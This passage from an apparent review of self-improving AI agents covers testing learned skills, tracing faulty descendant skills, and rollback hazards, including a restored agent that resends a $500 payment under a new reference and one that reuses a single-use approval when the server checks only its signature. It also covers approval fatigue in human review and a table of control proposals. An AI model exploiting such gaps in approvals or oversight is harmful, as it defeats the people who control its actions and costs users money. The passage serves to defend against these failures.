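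The case for testing skills before use is stronger, although the 72% was measured on the tasks the agent learned from. On 25 separate tasks, the tested skills raised success from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, even all 179 skills helped, raising the agent's score from 57.5% with its starting skills to 65.5%, but the tested 37 raised it to 69.0%.

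Finding every descendant is difficult because, as Shang and colleagues point out, existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in the model's input when it wrote a new one. Even that record might not narrow the search much. If the input includes the whole collection each time, every later skill counts as a descendant of a bad skill from round 1, and only testing can show which of them inherited the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a rollback as complete only for the descendants that someone has found. They recommend isolating suspect material and recording its connections before deleting it, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace the rest. Users and auditors should also be able to reopen a repair.

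A rollback can even cause new harm outside the agent. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, so it has no record of the payment and sends the money again. The bank would normally reject a duplicate, but the agent writes a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. In the paper's experiment, the agent repeated an action in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

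Restoring an agent can also bring back a used approval. In both attempts, the restored agent reused a single-use approval when the server checked only the approval's signature. The reuse failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not built, a program that would compare requests made after a restore with a log of earlier actions. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found related problems in five agent frameworks, where a correctly restored agent no longer matched the outside world. The shop should therefore keep its records of refunds and used approvals where a rollback cannot change them, and check a restored agent's permissions against the current list. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds almost no work on cancelling an agent's access once the permission behind it has lapsed.

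### Review by people and the pace of updates

People can check things that automated tests miss, such as whether a refund rule matches what the shop's managers decided. But they are slow. At five minutes per skill, reviewing all 179 skills in the experiment by Shang and colleagues would take about 15 hours, while reviewing only the 37 that passed the automatic tests would take about three. The reviewer would then never see skills that the tests wrongly rejected, which would make the agent somewhat less useful but add little risk.

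Asking people for approval more often does not necessarily give them more control. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start to approve them mechanically, but that with too few, a person may be asked only after an irreversible step. They would require approval only for consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, and show the reviewer what the agent would do, whose permission it is acting under, and which sources influenced the request.

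A fixed ceiling makes better use of people's time than approving every edit. The operator decides once how much the agent could ever be allowed to do, and then reviews new grants, increases based on evidence and changes with a wide reach. Automatic tests can handle small edits, with a person checking a sample. This arrangement combines proposals at very different stages of development:

| Proposal | What exists | Tests so far |
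|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling with evidence-based increases | Formal model | None |
| Succession of permissions | Prototype | 32 scripted cases, simulated crashes, two public systems |
| Credentials tied to tools and permissions | Working implementation | Groups of 5 to 20 agents, seven attacks |
| Credentials that also cover memory | Proposal | None |
| Tests before a skill enters use | Working system | 50 learning tasks, 225 others |
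| Server-side list of used approvals | Small demonstration | Blocked every attempt at reuse |
| Comparing requests after a restore with a log | Design | None |

None of these tests had people approve a steady stream of updates, so they don't show how many a reviewer could handle before approval became a formality.
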